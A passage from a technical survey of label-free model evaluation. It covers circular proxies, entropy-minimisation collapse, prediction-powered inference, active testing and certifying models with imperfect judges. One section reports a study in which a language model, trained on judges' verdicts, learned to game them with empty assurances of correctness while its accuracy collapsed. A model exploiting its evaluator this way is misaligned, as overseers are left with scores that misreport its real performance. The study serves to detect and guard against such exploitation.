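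All of this evidence comes from the method's inventors, but the contest entries are a useful test because the inventors didn't train those models for the experiment. However, consistency, like Jha and colleagues' stability score for single predictions, can't reveal an error that a model repeats under every change.

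## When does an evaluation without labels become circular?

An evaluation is circular if its result depends on the thing it was meant to test, so that it could not have exposed a failure. An evaluator can check for this by naming a way the model could be wrong and asking whether the score would then fall. For example, if a segmentation model always leaves out the edges of nuclei, its consistency under small changes doesn't fall. An evaluator who cites high consistency as evidence that the outlines include the edges is therefore arguing in a circle.

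An evaluation without labels is most plainly circular when it compares something with itself, as in the correlation of 1.00 between the ranking by CoEval's full panel and that same ranking. Most cases are harder to spot. The circularity can come from how the evaluator defines performance, from an assumption that only labels could check, from using one unchecked metric to check another, or from training a model on the score.

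### Performance defined as explanation quality

Groth, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation as Evaluation*, define an AI system's performance as the aggregated quality of the explanations it gives for its outputs. They have good reasons to look beyond labelled test sets. Whether a legal appeal will succeed depends on legislation that may have changed since the recorded cases. Fewer than one in ten clinical trials lead to a drug on the market, and trials fail for many different reasons. In science, the most interesting questions are still unanswered. Reviewers in all three fields already judge human work by its evidence and reasoning, and Groth and colleagues propose to judge AI systems the same way. A person or a language model scores each explanation for properties such as soundness, coherence, clarity and persuasiveness.

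Suppose performance is defined as the quality of a system's explanations. If the system predicts that a drug will work and gives a well-argued explanation, but the drug then fails, the score doesn't fall, because the explanation is as well argued as before. Under this definition, the unchanged score isn't even a measurement error.

Groth and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that explanation quality indicates performance, and this one can be tested. A researcher could have a system predict the results of completed trials and check whether its correct predictions come with better explanations. Some of the criteria might well help identify correct predictions. For example, soundness includes whether the premises are true or plausible, so an assessor who looked up the facts would mark down an explanation that misstated a drug's effects. But those facts come from outside the system and partly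 serve as labels.

Groth and colleagues' proof of concept tested more narrowly whether language models detect the intended strengths and weaknesses of an explanation, and whether the scores change when the assessor plays a lay reader. It used one real trial, which compared INM-176, an experimental drug for Alzheimer-type dementia, with a standard drug. Language models wrote explanations of why INM-176 was more effective. One set was meant to be sound and coherent but unclear and unpersuasive, and the other the reverse. The same three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wrote and assessed the explanations, although the researchers say that no model assessed its own.

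The scores for the first set mostly fitted the intentions, with 3 or 4 out of 5 for soundness and 2 or 3 for clarity. These are the scores for the second set:

| Criterion | Intended | Both assessors, default view | One assessor as lay reader | Claude as lay reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Low | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Coherence | Low | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Clarity | High | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Persuasiveness | High | 1 | 1 | 4 |

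Groth and colleagues conclude that the models assessed the intended qualities correctly in almost all cases. For this set that is too generous, since three of the four assessments gave the deliberately persuasive explanations the lowest score for persuasiveness. Claude, playing a lay reader, did find them persuasive, but also fairly coherent. (The paper's table names GPT as the other assessor, while its text names Gemini.)

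The study didn't test whether explanation quality tracks accuracy. It assumed that a prediction system existed and examined explanations for a single statement, so there were no predictions to check. The results also give a reason to doubt that quality tracks accuracy. Both sets of explanations defended the same statement, yet the default soundness scores were 4 for one set and 1 for the other, entirely because the researchers had asked for them to be written differently.

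### Assumptions that only labels can check

Kirsch and Gal objected that evaluators need target labels to check the assumption that a network is calibrated on the target data. An evaluation can rely on this assumption without being circular, but it becomes circular when the evaluator takes a high score as evidence of calibration. An average confidence of 95 per cent is not evidence of calibration, because a badly overconfident network can produce the same figure.

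Good results on labelled benchmarks don't remove the problem. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, estimate accuracy by adapting the network to the target images and counting how many of its answers change. The adaptation, called entropy minimisation, adjusts the network so that its predictions on unlabelled images become more confident. If the network already groups the images well, few answers should change. The method has four steps:

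1. Record the network's answers for 1,000 target images.
2. Adapt the network to the target data for 1,000 steps.
3. Find the images whose answer changed, and add up their confidence percentiles, so that a change counts for more if the network was confident at first.
4. Convert this total x into an estimated accuracy, in per cent, with the curve 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66.

A total of 100 gives an estimate of 47 per cent. The researchers fitted the curve on labelled ImageNet photographs, both clean and corrupted. On 23 other datasets the average error was 5.75 points, about 30 per cent lower than for the next best method, COT.

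If no answers change during the adaptation, the estimate is 75.7 per cent. A network that relied on a shortcut and kept giving the same wrong answers would therefore get this estimate even if its accuracy were close to zero. The low average error suggests that such cases were uncommon on the benchmarks. Someone with a new dataset has to assume they are uncommon there too, and would need labels to check.

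### What grades the metric?

An evaluator who grades a model by its explanations has to know that the explanations are good. The evaluator can score them with a metric, but then has to evaluate the metric too.

The problem is a practical one, because explanation methods often contradict each other. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four methods to one patient whom a network had classified as diabetic. One method counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while two others counted it as evidence for it. To choose between such explanations, Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, which tests how well the features an explanation names predict the model's output:

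1. Take the n features with the largest scores in the explanation, ignoring the signs.
2. Find the k examples in the dataset that are closest to the patient on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the patient from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every patient, and report the share of outputs predicted correctly.

Suppose a model uses two features and outputs "positive" whenever the first is above zero. If an explanation identifies the first feature, nearly all the nearest neighbours have the same output as the patient, and the score is close to 1. If it identifies the second feature, which is unrelated to the output, the neighbours are a mix of positives and negatives, and the score is about 0.5.

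Older metrics alter the supposedly important features and measure how much the output changes. Rawal and colleagues show that this can be circular as well. Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP also work by altering features and fitting a simple model to the results. With a suitable choice of alterations, LIME or SHAP gets the metric's best possible score by construction, so a high score is little evidence that their explanations are correct.

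Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that decide by race or gender on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. As a result, LIME or SHAP reports that a harmless feature was decisive. The researchers wrote explanations by hand that named either the protected feature or a harmless one, and checked which got the better score. AXE gave the better score to the correct explanation for all ten models. Two metrics that change features did so for only seven and three models, respectively.

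AXE doesn't measure whether the model's answers are right, because the calculation doesn't use the true labels. If someone reversed every label in a two-class dataset, a model's accuracy would drop from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, but every AXE score would stay the same. A model that predicts "no diabetes" for every patient gets a perfect AXE score whichever features the explanation includes, because it gives all the neighbours the same output.

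Even as a measure of faithfulness, AXE is imperfect, because it rewards features that predict the model's output whether or not the model used them. If two features always rise and fall together, an explanation that names the wrong one scores as well as one that names the right one. The false explanations in the test already scored between 0.68 and 0.77, compared with at least 0.95 for the correct ones.

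Rawal and colleagues could stop the regress without another metric because they knew from how the models were built which feature each one used. The follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), applies AXE to groups of models that make similar predictions for different reasons. It reports the same test with the same figures, so it isn't a second confirmation. But it describes a sensible use for the method, choosing between models already known to predict about equally well.

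### Training a network to be confident

A proxy that tracks accuracy well can stop doing so once a model is trained to optimise it. Entropy minimisation, for example, relies on the observation that low-entropy predictions are more often correct. A widely used version, Tent, adjusts a small set of the network's parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions on unlabelled target images. But *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that enlarging the logits or pushing every image towards the same class also lowers entropy, without making any answer more accurate.

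The adaptation helps for a while. In *The Entropy Enigma*, it raised accuracy on noisy ImageNet images by 12.4 points. The gain was still 10.5 points when the researchers adapted the network only to images it had initially got wrong, so the method does more than reinforce correct answers. It first gathers the images into tighter clusters close to the training images, but later the clusters drift away and accuracy falls. The clusters became more distinct in both phases in more than 98 per cent of cases, so a label-free measure of their distinctness would have shown an improvement even while accuracy was falling.

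The end point is often a network that predicts one class for every image, as Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, also observed. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace this collapse to a bias that exists before the adaptation starts. A distribution shift moves some images across the boundary between two classes, so the network predicts one class too often. The boundary stays fixed during adaptation, and lowering the entropy draws uncertain images further into the class that is already too common. The table shows how often the network predicted one class in three experiments:

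| Target data and class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from one hospital, "normal" | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue from another hospital, "normal" | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
| ImageNet photographs with heavy fog, "geyser" | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The same procedure nearly removed the bias at one hospital but produced a network that missed every tumour at the other. Nielen and colleagues prevent this collapse by giving each predicted class equal weight in the entropy. This raised average accuracy on the tissue images to 96.5 per cent, compared with 87.9 per cent for Tent. They warn that it may work less well when the classes are imbalanced.

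Collapse can also take a long time to appear. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation on streams of 7.5 million images whose corruptions changed gradually. On streams of medium difficulty, Tent was 1.4 per cent accurate, compared with 17.3 per cent for the unadapted network. Another method, ETA, had been 43.8 per cent accurate on an older benchmark a tenth as long, but was 1.1 per cent accurate here. Resetting the network to its original weights every 1,000 steps gave 38.9 per cent. The researchers needed labels to see the collapse and used separate labelled images to choose the interval between resets.

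### Training on a judge's verdicts

Language models can exploit a judge in much the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) train a language model on an evaluator's verdicts. The evaluator may be another model or the same one. In RLME, the model writes several solutions to each problem. The evaluator receives each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "yes". Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

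When a model with four billion parameters was trained with RLME as its own evaluator, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90 per cent. It stayed close to the accuracy of a model trained with the correct answers. The claim that RLME matches training with labels is based on this result, and the evidence is good for this early stage of training.

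To look for exploitation, Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. The solutions came to include empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, and many repetitions of the final answer. Accuracy also began to fall with two of the separate evaluators whose weights stayed fixed, so self-grading wasn't the only cause.

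Averaging the model's own verdicts with those of three other models, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, made the reward smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw the correct answers to 10 per cent of the problems, and declined only slightly with 1 per cent. Stopping training early would also avoid the collapse, but someone has to measure accuracy with labels to know when to stop.

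These careful checks count against using RLME entirely without labels. The evidence beyond mathematics is also more limited than the abstract suggests. Rentschler and Roberts say that the method generalises to settings where labels are unavailable, but their reading comprehension experiment combined the evaluator's verdicts with a reward for matching the correct answer. On a test of faithfulness to a given text, this combination scored 70.4 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for training with correct answers alone. On questions like those in the training data, it scored 57.0 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for training with correct answers alone. They don't report a run on these data that used only the verdicts.

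### Controls with a known answer

An evaluator can look for circularity by scoring a model that is known to be bad. This usually requires no target labels, because the fault is deliberate.

One control is a network trained on shuffled labels, which Adebayo and colleagues used to test attribution maps. With ten equally common classes, its accuracy on new images should be about 10 per cent. If a score rates this network about as highly as a normally trained one, it can't be measuring accuracy. A score based on agreement between networks would pass this test, because two networks trained on different random shuffles should also agree on only about 10 per cent of the images. Average confidence might fail, since a network that has memorised random labels can still be confident about new images.

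Developers can test for a subtler fault by planting a shortcut. They could stamp a small square on every malignant image in the training data, then make test copies of labelled source images with the square in random places. If the network's accuracy drops on these copies and the score doesn't, the score can't detect this kind of shortcut. Rentschler and Roberts ran a similar test with text. During training, they gave the model the correct answer along with each problem, and at test time they replaced it with a random one. Models trained with RLME's usual question learned to justify whatever answer they were given. So did models trained with labels, because the shortcut always led to the right answer during training. When the evaluator was instead asked whether the solution followed logically from the problem, the model solved over 80 per cent of the problems despite the misleading answers.

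A deliberately overconfident model is easy to make by multiplying a network's logits by a constant greater than one. Its answers stay the same, so an accuracy estimate should too. A harsher test uses a model that gives every image the same class with full confidence, which imitates the collapse that can occur under entropy minimisation. The model's accuracy is the share of images that belong to that class, but its average confidence is 100 per cent and its prediction entropy is zero.

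For language models, the evaluator can rescore the outputs with a judge from an unrelated model family. If the score drops sharply, it probably depended on the original judge's preferences. A score that stays high is weaker evidence that it did not, because models from different companies share many errors. The four judges in the RLME experiment came from different families, but all of them contributed to the reward, so the model could learn what persuaded most of them. A judge that plays no part in training is a stricter control, although arguments that fool the training judges may well fool it too.

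## How much does a small labelled sample add?

An evaluator who can afford a few hundred labels has a simple alternative to every proxy: draw inputs at random from the target data, label them and count the correct predictions. If the true accuracy is a and there are n labels, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n).

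If a model is 80 per cent accurate, an accuracy estimate from 200 labels has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5.5 points either way. The estimate requires no assumption about the distribution shift, because the labelled inputs come from the target data. They must be drawn at random, so a bank can't estimate its model's accuracy on all payments by labelling only those the model flagged.

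Papers on proxies usually report the average absolute error, which for random labels is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 2.3 points here. The table takes four results from earlier sections and gives the number of random labels that would produce the same average error at 80 per cent accuracy:

| Proxy and target data | Average error, in points | Random labels with the same error |
|---|---|---|
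| ALine-D, CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | about 840 |
| ATC, new collections and renditions of ImageNet | 2.2 | about 210 |
| ALine-D, wildlife cameras | 5.0 | about 40 |
| ATC, new subgroups in Living-17 | 14.5 | about 5 |

A proxy can therefore be as informative as hundreds of labels or almost none, and an evaluator without labels can't be sure which row a new dataset resembles. A randomly chosen labelled sample also provides an estimate of its own margin of error, but halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

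### Prediction-powered inference

Labels and proxies can also work together. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled dataset with machine predictions and obtain valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the system that made the predictions. To apply this to accuracy, let s be 1 if the model's answer to an input is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let f be the proxy's score for the same input, such as the model's confidence or a judge's verdict. Then

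estimate = (average of f over N unlabelled inputs) + (average of s − f over n labelled inputs).

Suppose a network's average confidence is 90 per cent on 10,000 unlabelled images. On 200 labelled images, its average confidence is 91 per cent and its accuracy is 80 per cent, so it is overconfident by 11 percentage points. Its estimated accuracy on the unlabelled images is therefore 90 − 11 = 79 per cent. This is slightly below 80 because the labelled images seem to have been a little easier than the rest.

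The estimate is unbiased however bad the proxy is. On average, the first term equals the mean of f and the second equals the accuracy minus the mean of f, so the mean of f cancels and leaves the accuracy. This works only if the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution.

A bad proxy can still make the estimate less precise, because the variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(s − f)/n.

If f is a coin toss, Var(s − f) is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the labels alone. The standard error with 200 labels rises from 2.8 to 4.5 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a tuning factor λ:

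estimate = labelled accuracy + λ × (average f, unlabelled − average f, labelled).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 ignores the proxy. The best value is Cov(s, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)], which an evaluator can estimate from the data. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. If the evaluator estimates λ from the same labels, the guarantee holds only for large samples.

With unlimited unlabelled data, the best λ multiplies the labels-only variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between f and s. A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 cuts the variance to 64 per cent, so 200 labels do the work of 200/0.64, or about 312:

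| Correlation between proxy and correctness | Variance that remains | Labels that 200 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 208 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 238 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 312 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 556 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1,053 |

With only 1,000 unlabelled inputs, the figure for a correlation of 0.6 falls from 312 to 286.

This correlation is across single inputs, so it is largely unrelated to the high correlations across datasets or models in earlier sections. Confidence that is the same for every prediction doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, however well calibrated it is. Proxies that produce one number for a whole dataset, such as the nuclear norm or the distance between features, can't be used in the formula as they stand. Even scores for single answers are often weak. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, Circe's average AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to a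 correlation of 0.37 for a model that is right 60 per cent of the time. With that correlation, 200 labels combined with the scores give about the same precision as 233 labels alone.

### How many labels can a judge save?

A language-model judge can supply f, but its uncorrected verdicts can rank good models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is 80 per cent accurate on yes-or-no questions, and two candidates are right wherever the judge is right. The first is also right on a quarter of the questions the judge gets wrong, so it is 85 per cent accurate and agrees with the judge 95 per cent of the time. The second is right on half of them, so it is 90 per cent accurate but agrees with the judge only 90 per cent of the time. The judge therefore ranks the worse candidate first. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens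 on yes-or-no questions when the candidates are strictly better than the judge in this way.

A labelled sample removes the bias, but Dorner and colleagues show that the judge then saves few labels. When every score is either right or wrong, no unbiased method beats the tuned estimate above, so using the judge is at best equivalent to having 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels. They also show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. In that case, using the judge is at best equivalent to doubling the number of labels, however many verdicts it gives.

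When a model is 90 per cent accurate, a judge can also be correct 90 per cent of the time by approving every answer, but its verdicts would not reduce the number of labels needed. Another judge with the same accuracy might catch all ten failures in every 100 answers and wrongly reject ten good ones. Half of its rejections would be false alarms, but its ρ² would be 0.44, so 200 labels would give as precise an estimate of the model's accuracy as 360 would without the judge.

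The limit applies when the evaluator draws the labelled inputs uniformly at random, the method doesn't model how the scores depend on the question, and judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for the tuned estimate rises from two to four. A similar limit of two applies to judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, though Dorner and colleagues prove this only for the tuned estimate.

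In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, one model's answers served as the key for marking another's. The possible saving in labels stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, the factor also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. When GPT-4 replaced expert raters in comparisons between chatbots, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, so a better judge doesn't help much if the model being judged has improved as well.

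### Choosing which inputs to label

The methods so far label a random sample. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose the inputs instead:

1. Train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the probability of each label, and use it to compute the expected loss of the evaluated model on every unlabelled input.
2. Draw an input with a probability proportional to its expected loss, and label it.
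3. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if the computation is affordable, and repeat.
4. Average the losses with weights that undo the selection.

Without step 4 the estimate would be too pessimistic, because the chosen inputs are harder than average. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N inputs, the weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the input was drawn. If all the remaining inputs were equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. The weighted estimate is unbiased whatever the surrogate's quality, provided that every input that could add to the loss has some chance of selection.

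How much this helps depends on the choice of probabilities. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 inputs are doubtful, with a 60 per cent chance of error, and the other 8,000 are easy, with a 10 per cent chance. The true accuracy is 80 per cent. Here are four ways to spend 200 labels:

| Selection | Labels on doubtful inputs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 2.8 |
| In proportion to the chance of error | 120 | 2.8 |
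| Neyman allocation | 58 | 2.4 |
| In proportion to a surrogate's estimate that puts easy inputs at 1% | 188 | 7.1 |

When every input has some chance of error, sampling in proportion to expected loss estimates accuracy no better than random sampling does, as the second row shows. Kossen and colleagues describe it as the best one can hope for, which is wrong for accuracy. It can help much more with losses that vary in size, such as cross-entropy, and Kossen and colleagues report much more precise estimates of test loss than uniform sampling gives.

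The last row shows the danger of an overconfident surrogate. Only about 12 of the labels go to easy inputs, so each error among them gets a very large weight. The estimate is still unbiased, but it would take more than 1,200 labels chosen this way to match the precision of 200 random ones. The same danger arises if the evaluated model is its own surrogate, because the inputs it gets confidently wrong are counted as easy.

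Neyman allocation, an old method from survey statistics, gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the scores within it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to written answers without training a surrogate, and reports results close to those of an ideal allocation on several benchmarks. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, keep the surrogate but reduce the computation it needs. Their surrogate is a language model with labelled examples in its prompt. It can be smaller than the evaluated model, and they don't update it as new labels arrive.

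Choosing which inputs to label helps most when the evaluator wants to compare two models. If two yes-or-no classifiers disagree on 10 per cent of the inputs, labels for the other 90 per cent can't affect the gap between their accuracies. Suppose the first classifier is right on 140 of 200 labelled disagreements. The estimated gap is 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.65 points. If the 200 labels were spread over all the inputs, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

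### Evaluating several models together

When the correct answer doesn't depend on which model is tested, the same labelled sample can be used to test every classifier. It can also answer questions that agreement between classifiers can't, such as whether the first of the three classifiers in the earlier example is 91 or 81 per cent accurate. With 200 randomly chosen labelled examples, the standard error at either accuracy is below 3 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell the two apart.

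*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* presents a method called SSME, which uses a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. From the classifiers' full probabilities on these inputs, it estimates the joint distribution of the probabilities and the true labels. Any performance measure can then be calculated from that estimate. The paper argues from theory and experiments that adding unlabelled data and more classifiers improves the estimates.

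An earlier method, from Gronsbell and Cai (2017) in *Semi-Supervised Approaches to Efficient Evaluation of Model Prediction Performance*, evaluates a single classifier. It uses labelled medical records to convert the classifier's scores into calibrated probabilities, then computes the classifier's performance from those probabilities on the unlabelled records. In large samples, this estimate always has lower variance than one based on the labels alone, provided the statistical model is correctly specified. Prediction-powered inference remains unbiased without a correctly specified model.

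### Certifying a model with an imperfect judge

Sometimes the question is only whether a model fails less often than some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test this with a small set of human labels and a large set of judge verdicts. The human labels give two rates, TPR, the share of failures that the judge flags, and FPR, the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is exactly the limit α, the judge should flag a share

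α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) α

of all answers. The model passes if the judge flags clearly less than α′, with a margin that allows for sampling error in the verdicts and in both rates.

Take a limit of 25 per cent, 10,000 verdicts and a 5 per cent risk of passing a model at the limit. Suppose 20 of 100 human-labelled answers are failures. The table gives the highest failure rate, after correction for the judge's errors, at which the model would pass:

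| Evidence | Passes below |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 17.9% |
| With a judge that flags 80% of failures and 20% of good answers | 13.9% |
| With a judge that flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers | 18.7% |
| With the same judge, if its rates were known exactly | 24.1% |

The 10,000 verdicts from the better judge add little, and using those from the worse judge makes the test stricter than ignoring them would. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's rates with 100 labels. Feng and colleagues call the distance to the ideal case the "oracle gap". They found it in simulations with these sample sizes and in tests on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers.

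Prediction-powered methods were usually more likely than Feng and colleagues' test to pass a good model, especially when the judge was poor. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their test shows how the judge errs, which helps in choosing a judge. Their claim of a finite-sample guarantee is a little strong, since the theorem holds only up to an error that shrinks as the samples grow. They warn that the approximation may not hold when failures are rare. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses the judge's two rates, in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate that can let them differ between kinds of output.

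### Combining several cheap signals

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the tuned estimate to several proxies at once. It estimates how accuracy varies with a property of the question, such as its difficulty. The method, LACE, starts from the accuracy on labelled questions near each difficulty level, then corrects it using the difference between the proxies' averages on the labelled questions and their averages on all questions. The weight of each proxy can change with difficulty.

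The experiments covered three models and eight benchmarks, with 500 questions from each. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the judge. The six signals were its average score, three comparisons with other models' answers, the evaluated model's stated confidence and the disagreement between three versions of the judge's prompt. For each model and benchmark, the researchers drew 100 random sets of 50, 100 or 200 labels. Relative efficiency is the mean squared error with labels alone divided by that of the method:

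| Method | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|
| LACE | 5.53 |
| Predicted correctness from all signals, no correction | 2.65 |
| LACE with the same weights at every difficulty | 1.57 |
| LACE with the judge's score alone | 1.05 |

LACE was the best method in all 72 combinations of model, benchmark and number of labels. A gain above two is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' findings, because the judge was probably much better than the three models, and the target was a profile rather than overall accuracy.

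The figure of 5.53 also applies only to the 500 questions in each pool. For accuracy on new questions of the same kind, the paper's own formula for the gain is

1 / [1 − (1 − π) R²],

where π is the labelled share of the pool and R² is the share of the variation in correctness that the signals explain. With 200 of 500 questions labelled, the gain can't exceed 2.5 even if the signals are perfect. For the pool itself, the corresponding formula implies that a gain of 5.53 needs an R² of about 0.82. That is surprisingly high when the judge's score alone adds almost nothing, and Zhang and colleagues don't report R² for the real benchmarks.

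### Separate labels for choosing and checking

Labels used to choose a proxy can't also provide a fair check of it, because the choice favours proxies that match the labels' sampling error. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 76 per cent, but its accuracy on 200 labelled examples is 80 per cent. An evaluator compares 20 proxies and picks the one whose estimate is closest to 80 per cent, which is 80.2. Checked against the same labels, the proxy appears to be off by 0.2 points, when its actual error is 4.2.

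Choosing a judge raises the same problem. If an evaluator tries ten judges on one labelled set, and each has a 5 per cent risk of passing an unsafe model, the risk that at least one passes it can be as high as 50 per cent. Feng and colleagues therefore require separate data for choosing the judge. If that is impossible, the evaluator can divide the permitted risk by the number of judges, which gives 0.5 per cent each in this example.

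Even a careful comparison can be unfair to methods that use no labels. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) derives the bias that remains in one adjusted validation score, which estimates each method's mean squared error from the shared labelled sample:

bias = d(1 − 2c).

Here d is the variance of the labels-only estimate, and c is the covariance between that estimate and the candidate's estimate, divided by d. With 200 labels and 80 per cent accuracy, d is 8 squared percentage points. The labels-only estimate has c = 1, so its score is too low by 8 squared percentage points, while a proxy that uses no labels has c = 0 and a score that is too high by the same amount. The paper proposes a further correction.

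The safest procedure is to split the labels at random, choose and fix the proxy using one part, and use the other part for the correction and the reported margin of error. However, this leaves fewer labels for the correction. If 100 of 400 labels are used to choose the proxy, the remaining 300 give as much precision as 469 labels without a proxy when the chosen proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with correctness, but only as much as 357 when the correlation is 0.4. Below a correlation of 0.5, using all 400 labels without a proxy would have been more precise. With few labels, it is therefore often better to choose one proxy in advance and rely on λ to limit the damage if it is poor.

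If the labels must also train the proxy, rotating which ones are held out makes better use of them than a single split. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) divides the labelled data into parts, trains the proxy on all but one, uses the remaining part to correct for the proxy's errors, and repeats this for each part. Its confidence intervals were more stable than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference, which had to set aside half the labels for training.

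Checking a proxy against 200 separate labels can reveal an error of 15 points. Confirming that the proxy is accurate to within 2 points would take about 1,500 randomly sampled labelled examples if the model's accuracy is 80 per cent, and an evaluator who has that many can report the accuracy measured on them instead.
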